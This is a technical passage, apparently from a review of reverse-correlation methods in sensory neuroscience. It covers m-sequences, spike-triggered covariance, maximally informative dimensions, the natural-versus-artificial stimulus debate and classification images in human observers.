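Under sparse noise, the second pixel cannot reach the threshold by itself, so it seems to have no effect. Under binary noise, the unit needs both pixels to reach the threshold, so they seem equally important. Only Gaussian noise gives the true ratio of 2:1, because the other two lack the spherical symmetry that the theorem requires.

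The dense connections between cortical neurons are another reason for the difference. Most neurons in monkey V1 are silent until stimulated, and a single bar excites only a few, so signals between cortical cells may stay below threshold and not affect the map. Ringach and Shapley therefore prefer stimuli that excite many cells at once. This is a fair argument against sparse noise, but it also means that a dense-noise map includes effects from the rest of the network as well as the cell's direct input.

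### Noise that is not random

Random noise is only white on average. In a recording of finite length, any two pixels will be slightly correlated by chance, which adds errors to the map. *M-sequences* were introduced to remove most of these errors. An m-sequence is a string of +1s and −1s that looks random but follows a fixed rule. A sequence of order n has a length of 2ⁿ − 1. The one of order 3 is

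+ + − + − − −

A shifted copy of this sequence starts one to six places later, with the skipped symbols moved to the end. The products of the copy and the original, taken term by term, add up to −1, so their correlation is −1/7. For a sequence of order 16, which takes 18 minutes to show at 60 frames a second, the correlation is about −0.000015. Two random sequences of that length would typically have a correlation of about 0.004, positive or negative. Every pixel on the screen can therefore use the same sequence, starting at a different place.

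Reid, Victor and Shapley (1997), in *The use of m-sequences in the analysis of visual neurons*, modulated a grid of 16 by 16 squares in this way. In a simple cell that preferred one direction of motion, the time to the strongest response varied more than twofold between the ON and OFF regions. This agrees with the tilted maps from flashed bars, although the stimulus was different. The two symbols can also stand for colours. Reid and Shapley used pairs of colours chosen so that switching between them affects only one of the three types of cone. They found that one class of cells in the monkey's geniculate nucleus gets input of opposite signs from two cone types.

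M-sequences can give misleading results for nonlinear cells, because the product of an m-sequence and a shifted copy of it is another shifted copy. In the example above, multiplying the sequence by a copy shifted one place gives a copy shifted five places. If a cell multiplies the brightness of two pixels, its output can therefore look exactly like a linear response to a third pixel that has no effect on it. M-sequences are also binary, so the bias for threshold units remains.

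### Restricting the noise to useful images

Most white noise patterns hardly affect a simple cell, because it responds to stripes at one angle and these rarely appear by chance in random pixels. *A Simple Reverse Correlation Scheme for the Identification of Visual Neurons* (Ringach, Sapiro and Shapley, 1996) gives this as the reason for *subspace reverse correlation*, which draws stimuli from a smaller set chosen with prior knowledge of the cell. The set S contains M *orthonormal* images, meaning that each has length 1 and the pixel-by-pixel products of any two add up to zero. Each frame shows one of these images, chosen at random.

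Suppose the image set S includes the negative of every image. The cell's map is the sum of all the images, each multiplied by the mean response to it minus the mean response to its negative. In a linear cell with filter w, this difference is proportional to w·s for image s, so the map is the part of w that can be built from the images in S. If a 28 by 28 filter consists only of coarse stripes, 100 gratings may be enough to build it. The experiment then has 100 dimensions instead of 784 and needs about an eighth as many spikes for the same error. Ringach and Shapley report that 10 to 15 minutes of recording gave maps of V1 cells that white noise could not have given in that time. Any part of the filter that can't be built from the images is missing from the map, so the gratings have to extend to finer stripes than the cell can resolve.

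*A subspace reverse-correlation technique for the study of visual neurons* (Ringach, Sapiro and Shapley, 1997) shows that the calculation also works if a fixed nonlinearity follows the filter. Schwartz and colleagues cite it for the narrower claim that there is no bias if the cell is linear or half-wave rectified. The narrower claim seems safer because a sequence of single gratings is a kind of sparse noise, with gratings in place of pixels, so a sharp threshold can hide a weakly weighted grating as it hid the second pixel in the table.

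Experimenters can use the same stimuli to measure a cell's preferences without assuming a filter. In later experiments, Ringach and Shapley showed gratings at angles 10 degrees apart, with a new grating every 17 to 20 milliseconds, and counted how often each angle had preceded a spike at a given delay. They also included blank frames, and inferred suppression when an angle preceded spikes less often than a blank did. Averaged over 242 V1 cells in macaque monkeys, the earliest response was an increase for all angles. In two example cells, the response to the preferred angle then grew only a little while the responses to other angles fell substantially. They inferred that the sharp tuning of V1 cells depends partly on inhibition.

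### The energy model

The standard description of a complex cell is the *energy model* of Adelson and Bergen (1985). It has two filters with the same angle and stripe width, but the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. The response is the sum of the squared outputs:

y = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

As a grating drifts across the receptive field, the two outputs vary as a cosine and a sine. The model squares and adds them, and because cos² + sin² is always 1, its response to stripes of the preferred orientation and spacing stays constant wherever they are. It also responds equally to a picture and its negative, because squaring removes the sign.

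This symmetry makes the STA zero. But stimuli with a large positive or negative w₁·x come before spikes more often than stimuli with a small one, so the stimuli before spikes are more spread out along w₁ than stimuli overall.

We can calculate the spread exactly. Let w₁ and w₂ be orthonormal and the noise Gaussian with unit variance, so that u₁ = w₁·x and u₂ = w₂·x are independent standard normal variables. Each stimulus counts in proportion to y, whose mean is E[u₁²] + E[u₂²] = 2. The variance along w₁ before spikes is

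E[y·u₁²] / E[y] = (E[u₁⁴] + E[u₁²]·E[u₂²]) / 2 = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

The same holds along w₂. For any direction v perpendicular to both, the output v·x is independent of y, so its variance before spikes is 1, the same as over all stimuli. In a 784-dimensional stimulus space, two directions therefore have a variance of 2 and the other 782 have a variance of 1.

### How spike-triggered covariance finds the directions

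Experimenters don't know w₁ and w₂ in advance and can't check every direction. *Spike-triggered covariance*, or STC, finds them with standard matrix algebra. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek introduced it in 1988 for a motion-sensitive neuron of the blowfly. Schwartz and colleagues describe a version with these steps:

1. Compute the STA and subtract from every stimulus its component along the STA, so that the rest of the analysis covers only what the STA missed.
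2. Take the stimuli that preceded spikes and compute their covariance matrix, which has one entry for each pair of pixels.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix. These are perpendicular directions, ordered from the one with the largest variance to the one with the smallest. The eigenvalue that belongs to each is the variance along it.
4. Keep the eigenvectors whose variance differs from that of the whole ensemble by more than chance.
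5. Compute the outputs of these filters for all stimuli, and estimate how the firing rate depends on them.

In one simulation of an energy-model cell, each stimulus consists of 48 numbers, and 50,000 stimuli produce 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average has no clear structure. Two eigenvalues of the spike-triggered covariance matrix are far above the rest, and their eigenvectors show the tilted stripes of the model's filters.

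Step 4 is necessary because eigenvalues vary by chance even if the stimulus has no effect on the cell. With n spikes, d dimensions and unit variance, they spread over roughly the range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², according to random-matrix theory. For the simulation this is 0.80 to 1.22, so a variance of 2 is easy to recognise. In real recordings the gap is often less clear. Experimenters then shift the spike train relative to the stimuli, as in the test for the STA, and record the largest and smallest eigenvalues of 1,000 shifted versions. If a real eigenvalue lies outside the range that contains 95 per cent of these, they accept the direction with the most extreme eigenvalue and remove it from the stimuli. They then repeat the test, because the range changes when there are fewer dimensions, and stop when all the remaining eigenvalues are within it.

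Variance can also be lower before spikes than overall. Suppose the firing rate is proportional to exp(−u²/2), where u is the filter output. The cell then fires most when u is near zero, and a large output of either sign suppresses it. Multiplying the bell curve of u by this rate gives a narrower bell curve with a variance of 1/2. Simoncelli and colleagues give the loose rule that a direction with increased variance is excitatory and one with decreased variance is suppressive.

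The rule can mislead because the analysis gives each filter a single label, but one filter can both excite a cell when its output is positive and take part in suppression. A refractory period also produces suppressive filters, because the stimuli shortly before a spike tend to be ones that did not cause an earlier spike. These filters may predict the response fairly well, even though nothing in the visual input suppresses the cell.

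The second Wiener kernel predicts the response as a sum of squares, whereas STC takes only the filters from the covariance, and step 5 does not assume how their outputs combine. This is an advantage for cells in which one signal divides another, because a sum of squares cannot represent the division. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell whose response to one filter is divided by the squared outputs of two others. From 30,444 spikes, the STA recovered the excitatory filter, and the eigenvectors with the two lowest eigenvalues gave the plane of the suppressive filters.

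### Real cells in V1

Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002) applied spike-triggered covariance (STC) to complex cells in cats. Schwartz and colleagues write that, for such cells, STC gives pairs of excitatory filters much like those of the energy model. Dividing the number of spikes by the number of stimuli at each combination of the two filters' outputs also supports the model, because the resulting firing rate rises in all directions from the point where both outputs are zero.

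Rust and colleagues (2005) found that both simple and complex cells in macaque V1 had suppressive filters as well as the expected excitatory ones. In the textbook models, a simple cell has one filter and a complex cell has two. The recorded cells of both types could have more, and a cell counted as simple if it had an informative spike-triggered average (STA) in addition to its other filters.

Step 5 was difficult because there were so many filters. With 20 bins per filter, two filters require 400 bins and six require 64 million, far more than the number of spikes in any recording. Rust and colleagues noticed that the firing rate had elliptical contours for pairs of excitatory filters and for pairs of suppressive ones, as it would if the cell added up weighted squares of the filter outputs. They therefore combined the excitatory outputs into one sum of squares and the suppressive outputs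 into another, and estimated how the firing rate depends on the two sums. This approach assumed a sum of squares within each group but allowed the two sums to interact in any way.

The number of filters found with STC is also only a minimum. A filter with a weak effect may not pass the significance test. A cell could in principle also respond to some direction without changing the mean or variance of the stimuli that precede spikes, although most known nonlinearities in neurons change at least one of them.

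### Recovering the individual filters

STC can find the right number of filters without identifying the ones the cell uses. In the energy model, replacing w₁ and w₂ with (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2 leaves the sum of the squared outputs unchanged for every stimulus, so no experiment on the cell's responses can distinguish the two pairs. STC recovers the plane that contains the filters, but noise determines which pair of perpendicular directions it returns within that plane.

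The problem is worse if the responses distinguish the filters but the analysis still mixes them. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are two neighbouring spots of light, and the cell squares each filter's output only when it is positive. Then the STA is 0.80·(w₁ + w₂), which looks like one wide spot. The other significant direction must be perpendicular to the STA, so it is w₁ − w₂, a bright spot next to a dark one. An experimenter might conclude that the cell has an edge-detecting filter, when its filters are actually two small spots of light and it has no sensitivity to darkness.

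*Spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorisation* was designed for such cells. Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, approximate each stimulus before a spike as a weighted sum of a few parts, and forbid negative pixel values in the parts. This rules out the bright-and-dark pattern w₁ − w₂, and in practice the parts tend to be small separate spots. By recording from ganglion cells and bipolar cells at once in the salamander retina, the researchers showed that the parts found for ganglion cells matched the receptive fields of the bipolar cells that feed them. This is stronger evidence than a good prediction of the spikes, because it compares the filters with actual cells. The restriction suits the retina because the central region of a bipolar cell's receptive field has a single sign, but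 it would have to be changed for a simple cell in V1, whose filter needs both bright and dark stripes.

Another way to identify the filters is to assume that they are copies of each other. *Convolutional Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis for Neural Subunit Models* (Wu, Park and Pillow, 2015) looks for one small filter that, repeated at many positions, reproduces the measured STA and covariance. This fits the idea that a complex cell adds up the outputs of many similar simple cells. It also needs much less data, because there are fewer numbers to estimate. A covariance matrix for 28 by 28 pixels has 307,720 different entries, while a 5 by 5 filter with a separate strength at each of its 576 positions has 601 numbers.

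### Too few spikes and the wrong noise

STC needs more spikes than the STA. Suppose a complex cell also fires without any stimulus, so that its rate is 8 + u₁² + u₂². Four fifths of its spikes are then unrelated to the noise, and the variance along w₁ falls from 2 to 12/10 = 1.2. With 784 pixels and 10,000 spikes, chance alone spreads the eigenvalues from about 0.52 to 1.64, so the two filters cannot be distinguished from chance. The upper end of this range falls below 1.2 only after about 86,000 spikes, or 110 per dimension, which is close to the rule of thumb of 100 that Rust and colleagues derived from their recordings.

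STC also requires Gaussian stimuli, whereas spherical symmetry is enough for the STA. If all stimuli have the same length, one with a large component along the filter must have smaller components in other directions. The variance in those directions is then lower among the stimuli that precede spikes, even though those directions do not affect the cell. Among spherically symmetric distributions, only Gaussian white noise has independent components, which prevents this effect.

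Binary noise can make spike-triggered covariance (STC) find false filters. For example, if two pixels x₁ and x₂ are each either +1 or −1, a unit that fires only when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 responds only to the stimulus (+1, +1). The difference x₁ − x₂ is then zero before every spike, while over all stimuli it varies as much as the sum does. STC therefore finds a strong suppressive filter for the difference, although the unit responds only to the sum. Schwartz and colleagues found the same effect in their simulated cell with two suppressive filters. With binary noise, STC gave four significant suppressive directions, and the two false ones consisted of a few isolated bright pixels. Rust and colleagues found similar artefacts in real recordings.

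Schwartz and colleagues removed part of the problem by sorting the stimuli into groups with similar outputs of the excitatory filter and whitening each group separately. In the simulation, this left only the two real suppressive directions. They call this a partial correction and know of no general one. Besides the control run with Gaussian noise, they recommend simulating a cell with one filter under the same stimuli, since any significant spike-triggered covariance (STC) direction in that simulation must be false.

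Bayesian STC addresses both problems by fitting an explicit model of the cell. In *Bayesian Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis* (2011), Park and Pillow begin with a firing rate of the form

exp(a + b·x + ½·xᵀCx)

where a is a number, b is a filter and C is a matrix. If the stimuli are Gaussian white noise with unit variance, the stimuli before spikes are Gaussian too. An eigenvector of C with eigenvalue c, which has to be below 1, is then a direction with variance 1/(1 − c). So c = 0.5 gives a variance of 2, and c = −1 gives 1/2. Ordinary STC is thus a quick way to fit this model to Gaussian data.

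If the stimuli are not Gaussian, one can still fit a, b and C by maximum likelihood. In the two-pixel example, this avoids treating the missing stimuli as evidence of suppression, because the fit compares the stimuli that led to spikes with those the experimenter showed. A prior that favours a small number of smooth filters reduces the number of spikes required. Unlike ordinary STC, the fit assumes a particular form for the nonlinearity. It also cannot distinguish between two cells that respond identically to every binary pattern if all the stimuli are binary.

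## Receptive fields that change with the stimuli

Noise, flashed bars and random gratings look nothing like what an animal normally sees. A filter measured with artificial stimuli often poorly predicts responses to natural images or sounds, and measuring it again with natural stimuli gives a different filter. This is the main objection to reverse correlation within neuroscience. If a cell consisted of one fixed filter and one fixed function g, any rich enough set of stimuli would give the same filter when analysed properly.

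### Two filters for one cell

For neurons in the higher parts of the auditory system, researchers usually compute the filter from the sound's spectrogram, with a weight for each frequency band at each delay. Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*, measured such filters for seven neurons in the forebrains of three songbirds. They played zebra finch songs and sequences of short tones that matched the songs in power spectrum and in the mean and variance of their durations and gaps. After whitening, the filter computed from the songs still differed clearly from the one computed from the tones for the same cell.

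Theunissen and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinear responses, such as adaptation, because they consider the second-order statistics of the two sets of sounds equivalent. But their correlation matrices show strong correlations between frequency bands in the songs and weak ones in the tones, so the statistics weren't quite equivalent. Whitening should still remove the effect of those correlations for a linear cell, so their conclusion mostly holds.

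Two sets of stimuli that cover different ranges can also give different filters for a perfectly linear cell, and this explanation has to be ruled out. Whitening amplifies noise in directions where the stimuli hardly vary, so experimenters leave those directions out. Theunissen and colleagues simulated a linear cell that responds to one frequency at one instant. Songs, tones and speech all gave a blurred version of its filter, because none of them contains modulations fine enough to reproduce a sharp point.

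They also tested one complex cell in a monkey's V1. One stimulus was a sequence of random gratings, 72 a second. The other was a movie that imitated eye movements across a photograph, so the picture jumped about three times a second. Each filter then had to predict the cell's response to new natural movies:

| Stimuli used to measure the filter | Correction for correlations | Correlation with the actual response |
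|---|---|---|
| Gratings | None | 0.52 |
| Natural movie | None | 0.48 |
| Natural movie | Partial, assuming the same correlations everywhere in the picture | 0.67 |
| Natural movie | Full whitening | 0.84 |

The filter estimated from the natural movie was tuned to coarser stripes than the grating filter, and its excitation was followed by suppression, which the grating filter did not show. The test gave the natural-movie filter an advantage because it measured only how well the filters predicted responses to natural movies. The result also comes from a single cell, so it is weak evidence.

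In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) repeated the comparison with more cells in awake macaques. On average, models fitted to natural stimuli predicted responses to new natural stimuli more than twice as accurately as models fitted to gratings, and they were more accurate for over three quarters of the cells. The two sets of models differed mainly in their inhibitory parts.

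The best-controlled comparison is probably from hearing. Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012), in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, played guinea pigs the calls of their own species and artificial "ripples", sounds whose spectrum rises and falls in drifting waves. They matched the calls and ripples in spectrum, average power and rate of modulation. The calls gave a significant filter for 62 per cent of cells in the auditory cortex and the ripples for 68 per cent, and 42 cells had both. Two noisy estimates of the same filter always differ a little, so they simulated the spikes of linear cells to see how large a difference to expect. In many real cells, the two filters differed by more than that in best frequency, delay, bandwidth and overall shape.

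Receptive fields do not always change with the stimulus. *Stimulus-invariant processing and spectrotemporal reverse correlation in primary auditory cortex* reports very similar filters from several kinds of synthetic broadband sound. The result does not show whether natural sounds would also give similar filters.

### Adaptation or approximation

A filter can change with the stimuli for two reasons. The cell may adapt and process the same input differently after some time in a new environment. Or the cell may be fixed but nonlinear, in which case its best linear approximation depends on the stimuli used. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to part of a curve depends on which part is fitted.

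The second cause can even give weight to inputs that the cell ignores. Suppose a cell responds to the sound level in band a and is deaf to band b. We measure both levels as deviations from their averages. Level a is 0 half of the time, and −1 or +1 a quarter of the time each. The cell fires (1 + a)² spikes, which is 0, 1 or 4. Level b is −1 half of the time and +1 the other half. Here are three ensembles that fit this description:

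| Ensemble | b when a = 0 | b when a = −1 or +1 | Best linear filter (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1 or +1 equally often | −1 or +1 equally often | (2, 0) |
| Matched | −1 | +1 | (2, 0.5) |
| Opposed | +1 | −1 | (2, −0.5) |

In all three ensembles, a and b are uncorrelated and have the same variances, so whitening can't remove the difference. Yet band b appears to have no effect in the first ensemble, to excite the cell in the second and to inhibit it in the third. In the second and third, b is correlated with how far a is from its average, so the effect of a² on the cell's response appears to be an effect of b.

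The linear model fits the matched ensemble perfectly. The number of spikes equals 1.5 + 2a + 0.5b for every stimulus, so no test within that ensemble would reveal the mistake about band b. In the opposed ensemble, the same formula is wrong by one spike for every stimulus. Accurate predictions of responses to natural stimuli are therefore weaker evidence for a filter than they seem, if the test stimuli have the same structure as the ones used to measure it.

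*The Consequences of Response Nonlinearities for Interpretation of Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* (Christianson, Sahani and Linden, 2008) demonstrated this effect mathematically and in simulations of auditory neurons. Simple nonlinearities produced filters that extended to frequencies and delays that did not affect the simulated cell, even when the stimuli were uncorrelated. Only stimuli with fully independent values reliably avoided these false regions. Filters estimated from such stimuli can still omit a region that affects the cell, as the filter from binary noise omitted the second pixel of the threshold unit in the first section. Christianson and colleagues conclude that a filter that changes with the stimuli does not by itself show that the cell adapts.

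Telling the two causes apart takes a further experiment or a better model:

- Insert the same test stimulus into both ensembles, making it long enough to fill the cell's memory. A fixed cell responds to it in the same way both times, and an adapting cell does not.
- Switch from one ensemble to the other and measure how long the filter takes to change. For a fixed cell, the change is complete as soon as the old stimuli have dropped out of its memory, which is usually a fraction of a second.
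- Fit a nonlinear model to the responses in one ensemble, then calculate which linear filter this model would give in the other. If the measured filter agrees, adaptation isn't needed to explain the change.

*Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* compares how neurons in the cat's V1 respond to natural scenes and to noise of matched brightness and contrast. Over 40 seconds to many minutes, the neurons' filters became more sensitive to spatial frequencies that were scarce in the stimuli. A cell with fixed properties and a short memory could not change so slowly, so at least part of the effect in V1 is real adaptation.

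For faster changes, the distinction is partly a matter of definition. If a cell becomes less sensitive within 100 milliseconds of a loud sound, one can equally well describe it as adapting or as computing a fixed nonlinear function of the last 200 milliseconds of sound.

### The most informative filter

Another approach is to keep the natural stimuli and replace the average with something that does not require Gaussian noise. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, proposed searching for *maximally informative dimensions*. The method takes a candidate filter v and computes its output u = v·x for every stimulus. It then compares two histograms, P(u) for all stimuli and P(u | spike) for the stimuli that preceded spikes. The score of the candidate is

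I(v) = Σ P(u | spike) · log₂[P(u | spike) / P(u)]

where the sum runs over the bins of the histogram. This is the information, in bits, that one spike gives about the filter output. If v has nothing to do with the response, the two histograms are the same and the score is zero. The search adjusts v until the score is as high as possible.

The unit from the first section fires whenever w·x is above zero. Under Gaussian white noise, a spike rules out negative values of w·x and doubles the probability of the positive ones, so w scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A candidate at 45 degrees to w scores 0.28 bits, and one at right angles scores zero.

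No other filter scores higher than the true one, whatever the distribution of the stimuli. In a cell with one filter w, a spike depends on the stimulus x only through w·x, so it carries no more information about any other feature of the stimulus than about w·x. An irrelevant feature that is correlated with w·x will get a positive score, but not a higher one. Correlations in the stimuli can bias the STA, and whitening is guaranteed to remove this bias only if the stimulus distribution is elliptical or the cell is linear.

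Sharpee and colleagues simulated a simple cell that responds to patches of 30 by 30 pixels from photographs. They measured the overlap between the estimated and true filters as the cosine of the angle between them. The whitened STA had an overlap of only 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. They used the exact firing probabilities in place of counted spikes, so a lack of data did not cause the error. When they replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations, whitening recovered the filter. The failure therefore came from the non-Gaussian structure of the photographs. Maximising information on the photographs, with about 50,000 spikes, gave an overlap of 0.92, an angle of 23 degrees.

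In another simulation, Sharpee and colleagues tested a model auditory neuron with recordings of English and Russian prose. The STAs from the two languages differed from each other and from the neuron's true filter, whereas the most informative filters from both languages were almost identical to the true filter.

The method needs a lot of data. For D stimulus values and N spikes, the overlap falls short of 1 by roughly D/(2N), the same order of error as the STA with Gaussian stimuli. This formula describes how the error scales better than it predicts its size. For 900 pixels and 50,000 spikes, it gives an overlap of 0.99, but the overlap in the simulation was 0.92. The simulated cell also fired in only about one frame in 20, so 50,000 spikes took a million frames, which would be more than four and a half hours of recording at 60 frames a second.

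Finding the maximum is also harder than computing an average. No formula gives the best v, so a computer has to search for it by climbing from a starting point, and it may get stuck on a local peak. Sharpee and colleagues used *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a lower score to escape such peaks, and does so less often as the search goes on. Their results were reproducible from different starting points, but this does not guarantee that the search found the highest peak.

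A high information score can also be misleading. For a simulated complex cell, a single optimal filter captured about 60 per cent of the information in a spike, but a randomly chosen filter had a good chance of doing as well because natural scenes are strongly correlated. Searching for two filters at once raised the figure to about 90 per cent, which matched the true pair within the error of the estimate. This search needs slower annealing, and its error is about twice as large for the same number of spikes.

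The method also cannot recover the filter when the stimuli do not determine it. With the binary pixels and the threshold unit from the first section, the candidate filters (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 1.9) all score exactly 1 bit.

Sharpee and colleagues suggest that if the most informative filter changes with the stimuli, one can interpret the change as adaptation. That interpretation is safe only if the search includes as many filters as the cell has. As they show, when the stimuli are correlated, searching for one filter in a cell that has two can give a direction outside the plane that the two filters span. That direction depends on the stimuli, so the result could change between ensembles even if the cell did not. Christianson and colleagues make the same point about any model that is too restricted for the cell.

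### The exchange of 2005

Nicole Rust, who had helped develop this method for natural stimuli, soon co-wrote the best-known argument against relying on natural stimuli. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published Rust and Movshon (2005), *In praise of artifice*, together with an opposing article, Felsen and Dan (2005), *A natural approach to studying vision*.

Rust and Movshon agree that a theory of vision has to predict responses to natural scenes, but they object to using such scenes to build the theory. The features of a natural scene are correlated with one another, so a feature that tends to precede spikes may have caused them or merely accompanied the cause. Removing the correlations is easy if the cell is simple. If its workings are unknown, the experimenter has to assume a form for them, even though the purpose of the experiment was to discover that form.

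Rust and Movshon also offer an explanation for the poor predictions that doesn't require anything special about natural scenes. Spike-triggered methods fit a particular model, usually a linear-nonlinear one, which leaves out several known mechanisms in V1. Cells there adjust their sensitivity to brightness and contrast, adapt to recent stimuli, and respond less when a pattern surrounds their receptive field. A model without these mechanisms should fail on natural scenes, which engage most of them at once. According to Rust and Movshon, physiologists discovered all of these mechanisms with bars, gratings and other synthetic stimuli rather than natural images. They argue that if a model with all of them still failed, the failure would not reveal what was missing, and finding out would again take stimuli designed to test one hypothesis at a time.

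Their historical argument is strong. They also write that no one has shown a response of V1 cells to natural stimuli that the full model can't capture, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. No one could have tested it because, as they concede, no method yet exists for fitting the full model to an individual cell.

Felsen and Dan want to understand how neural circuits process what an animal actually encounters. This requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli, and they doubt that simple stimuli are enough. The comparisons above support them. If a cell adapts to its surroundings, gratings put it into a state that it may never be in outside the laboratory, and even a perfect description of that state would not describe how the cell behaves in natural conditions. With hypothesis-driven stimuli, experimenters also find only the mechanisms they think of testing, which is a drawback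 that reverse correlation was supposed to avoid. And some cells hardly respond to noise. Rust and Movshon accept this last argument for higher visual areas, where natural stimuli may be the only way to begin, but they consider research on V1 to be past that stage.

Both sides accept the same final test, which *Do we know what the early visual system does?* (2005) describes as predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones. They disagree about whether the available models are good enough. If a model can represent everything the cell does, either kind of stimulus will identify it, as long as the stimuli exercise all its parts. If the model is too simple, fitting it to one kind of stimulus gives the best approximation for that kind and a poor one for the other. In 2005 the models were too simple, so both sides could point to real failures. *Input-Specific Gain Modulation by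 Local Sensory Context Shapes Cortical and Thalamic Responses* notes that linear filters still capture less than half of the reliable variation in auditory cortex responses.

### Richer models of the cell

Since then, researchers have fitted *convolutional networks* to neurons. These networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image, pass the outputs through a simple nonlinearity, and repeat this over several layers. McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, fitted them to ganglion cells of the salamander retina, using white noise and natural scenes. The networks predicted responses to natural scenes almost as well as the cells' own variability allows, and much better than linear-nonlinear models did. They also outperformed linear-nonlinear models on the kind of stimulus they had not been fitted to, as one would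 expect if fitted filters changed with the stimuli partly because the models were too simple. Natural scenes still required a richer set of filters inside the network than white noise did, so a model fitted to noise alone can lack parts that matter for natural vision.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, fitted a network only to natural scenes and then tested it with artificial stimuli. The network reproduced several effects that physiologists had discovered in the retina with such stimuli, including a burst of activity when a regular series of flashes suddenly stops. Its hidden units also resembled real retinal cells. Rust and Movshon recommend the opposite order, building the model with artificial stimuli and testing it with natural ones. At least for the retina, the result weakens their claim that correlations in natural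 scenes make such scenes useless for finding mechanisms. But the researchers knew which effects to test for only because of earlier experiments with artificial stimuli.

The evidence from V1 is harder to interpret. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, fitted a network to the responses of 355 neurons in anaesthetised macaques to 270 natural images. Its predictions for new images had an average correlation of 0.56 with the measured responses, and the cells' variability limited the possible correlation to 0.85. A linear model of the pixels had a correlation of 0.008. This is weak evidence against linear filters, because each image had 1,089 pixels and at most 216 images were available for fitting, so the linear model had about five times as many weights as examples. Kindel and colleagues did not test either model on noise.

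More recent work tends to favour complex stimuli, though not necessarily photographs. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (March 2025) argues that the few simple stimuli conventionally used are inadequate for V1, because they cover only a small part of the range of features a cell might respond to. This argument applies mainly to small sets of gratings, since white noise covers every direction in the stimulus space.

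Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a large network on recordings from the visual cortex of many mice watching natural videos. The network also predicted responses to types of stimuli it had not been trained on, such as moving dots and noise patterns. With enough data and a flexible enough model, natural stimuli can therefore yield a description that also applies to artificial ones. However, this description is a network with a very large number of weights, which cannot be inspected by eye as a filter can.

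## Human observers and classification images

Reverse correlation can also be used to study human observers. An experimenter shows someone many noisy pictures, asks the same question about each, and sorts the noise by the answer. The *classification image* is the average noise for one answer minus the average noise for the other. Because the calculation uses the person's answers in place of a neuron's spikes, the result describes the whole path from eye to decision instead of a single cell. Researchers later applied the same calculation to trained image classifiers, which also give an answer for each picture.

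### From tones to lines

The first experiments of this kind were in hearing. In 1965, Albert Ahumada, then a graduate student, recorded the sounds from an experiment in which listeners had to detect a tone in noise. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recalls that the tone was too faint to find in the digitised tapes. He started again with a narrower band of noise, played the same tape many times and averaged the listeners' ratings. The ratings depended mostly on the energy in a narrow band around the tone's frequency when the tone was present, and on a wider band when it was absent. A listener with a single linear filter would use the same band in both cases.

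In 1996, Ahumada published a visual version that tested *vernier acuity*, the ability to see whether two lines are aligned. The observer saw two horizontal lines side by side in noise. The right line was either level with the left one or one pixel higher, and the observer had to say which. Call the level lines signal 1 and the offset lines signal 2, and number the two answers in the same way. If n̄ₛᵣ is the mean noise over all trials with signal s and response r, the classification image is

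c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

The first bracket contains the noise that led to the answer "offset", and the second contains the noise that led to "level". Keeping the four groups separate gives each signal equal weight in both brackets, so the lines cancel. If we pooled the complete pictures by answer, the lines would show up in the result because the observer was usually right.

Ahumada himself was the observer in one set of 1,600 trials. An ideal observer would ignore the left line, since it never moves, but Ahumada's classification image had weights on both sides. He was therefore comparing the two lines, presumably because he was unsure of their exact position. This uncertainty would also explain why the classification image was blurrier than the eye's optics alone would make it.

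### The linear observer model

Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews the methods that grew out of this work, many of which rest on a *linear observer model*. The observer has a *template* w, with one weight for each pixel, and computes the weighted sum w·x of the stimulus x. The nervous system adds some random *internal noise* ε, which is why people can answer differently when they see the same picture again. The observer gives answer 2 if

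w·x + ε > b

and answer 1 otherwise. The criterion b sets how readily the observer says "offset". This is a linear-nonlinear model with an answer in place of a spike.

If the external noise is Gaussian and white, each of the four averages is a multiple of w, apart from sampling error. The multiple is positive for answer 2 and negative for answer 1, so c is proportional to the template. The proof is the same as for the STA.

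Ahumada also calculates the multiples for the case where w has length 1 and the external noise has unit variance. For a signal with error rate p, the mean noise has length αφ(z)/p on error trials and αφ(z)/(1 − p) on correct trials. Here α² is the share of the decision's variance that comes from the external noise, z is the point beyond which the standard normal curve has tail area p, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z.

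The table assumes 1,600 trials, an error rate of 25 per cent for both signals, and internal noise as strong as the external noise (α² = 0.5).

| Signal | Answer | Trials | Mean noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | "Offset" (error) | 200 | 0.90·w |
| Level | "Level" | 600 | −0.30·w |
| Offset | "Offset" | 600 | 0.30·w |
| Offset | "Level" (error) | 200 | −0.90·w |

The averages from errors are three times as long as the others, because only unusual noise makes the observer answer wrongly. Ahumada had noticed in his first images that the errors gave clearer pictures, so he subtracted averages instead of totals, a choice he considered arbitrary at the time. His later analysis showed that subtracting averages is close to the best choice if the two signals are equally frequent and have similar error rates. Otherwise, the more frequent signal and the one with more errors should get more weight.

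In the example, c equals 2.40·w plus sampling error. For a 28-by-28-pixel picture, the error's length is about 3.2, so c points roughly 53 degrees away from the template. Experimenters usually have to smooth such an image before they can read it, as Ahumada did.

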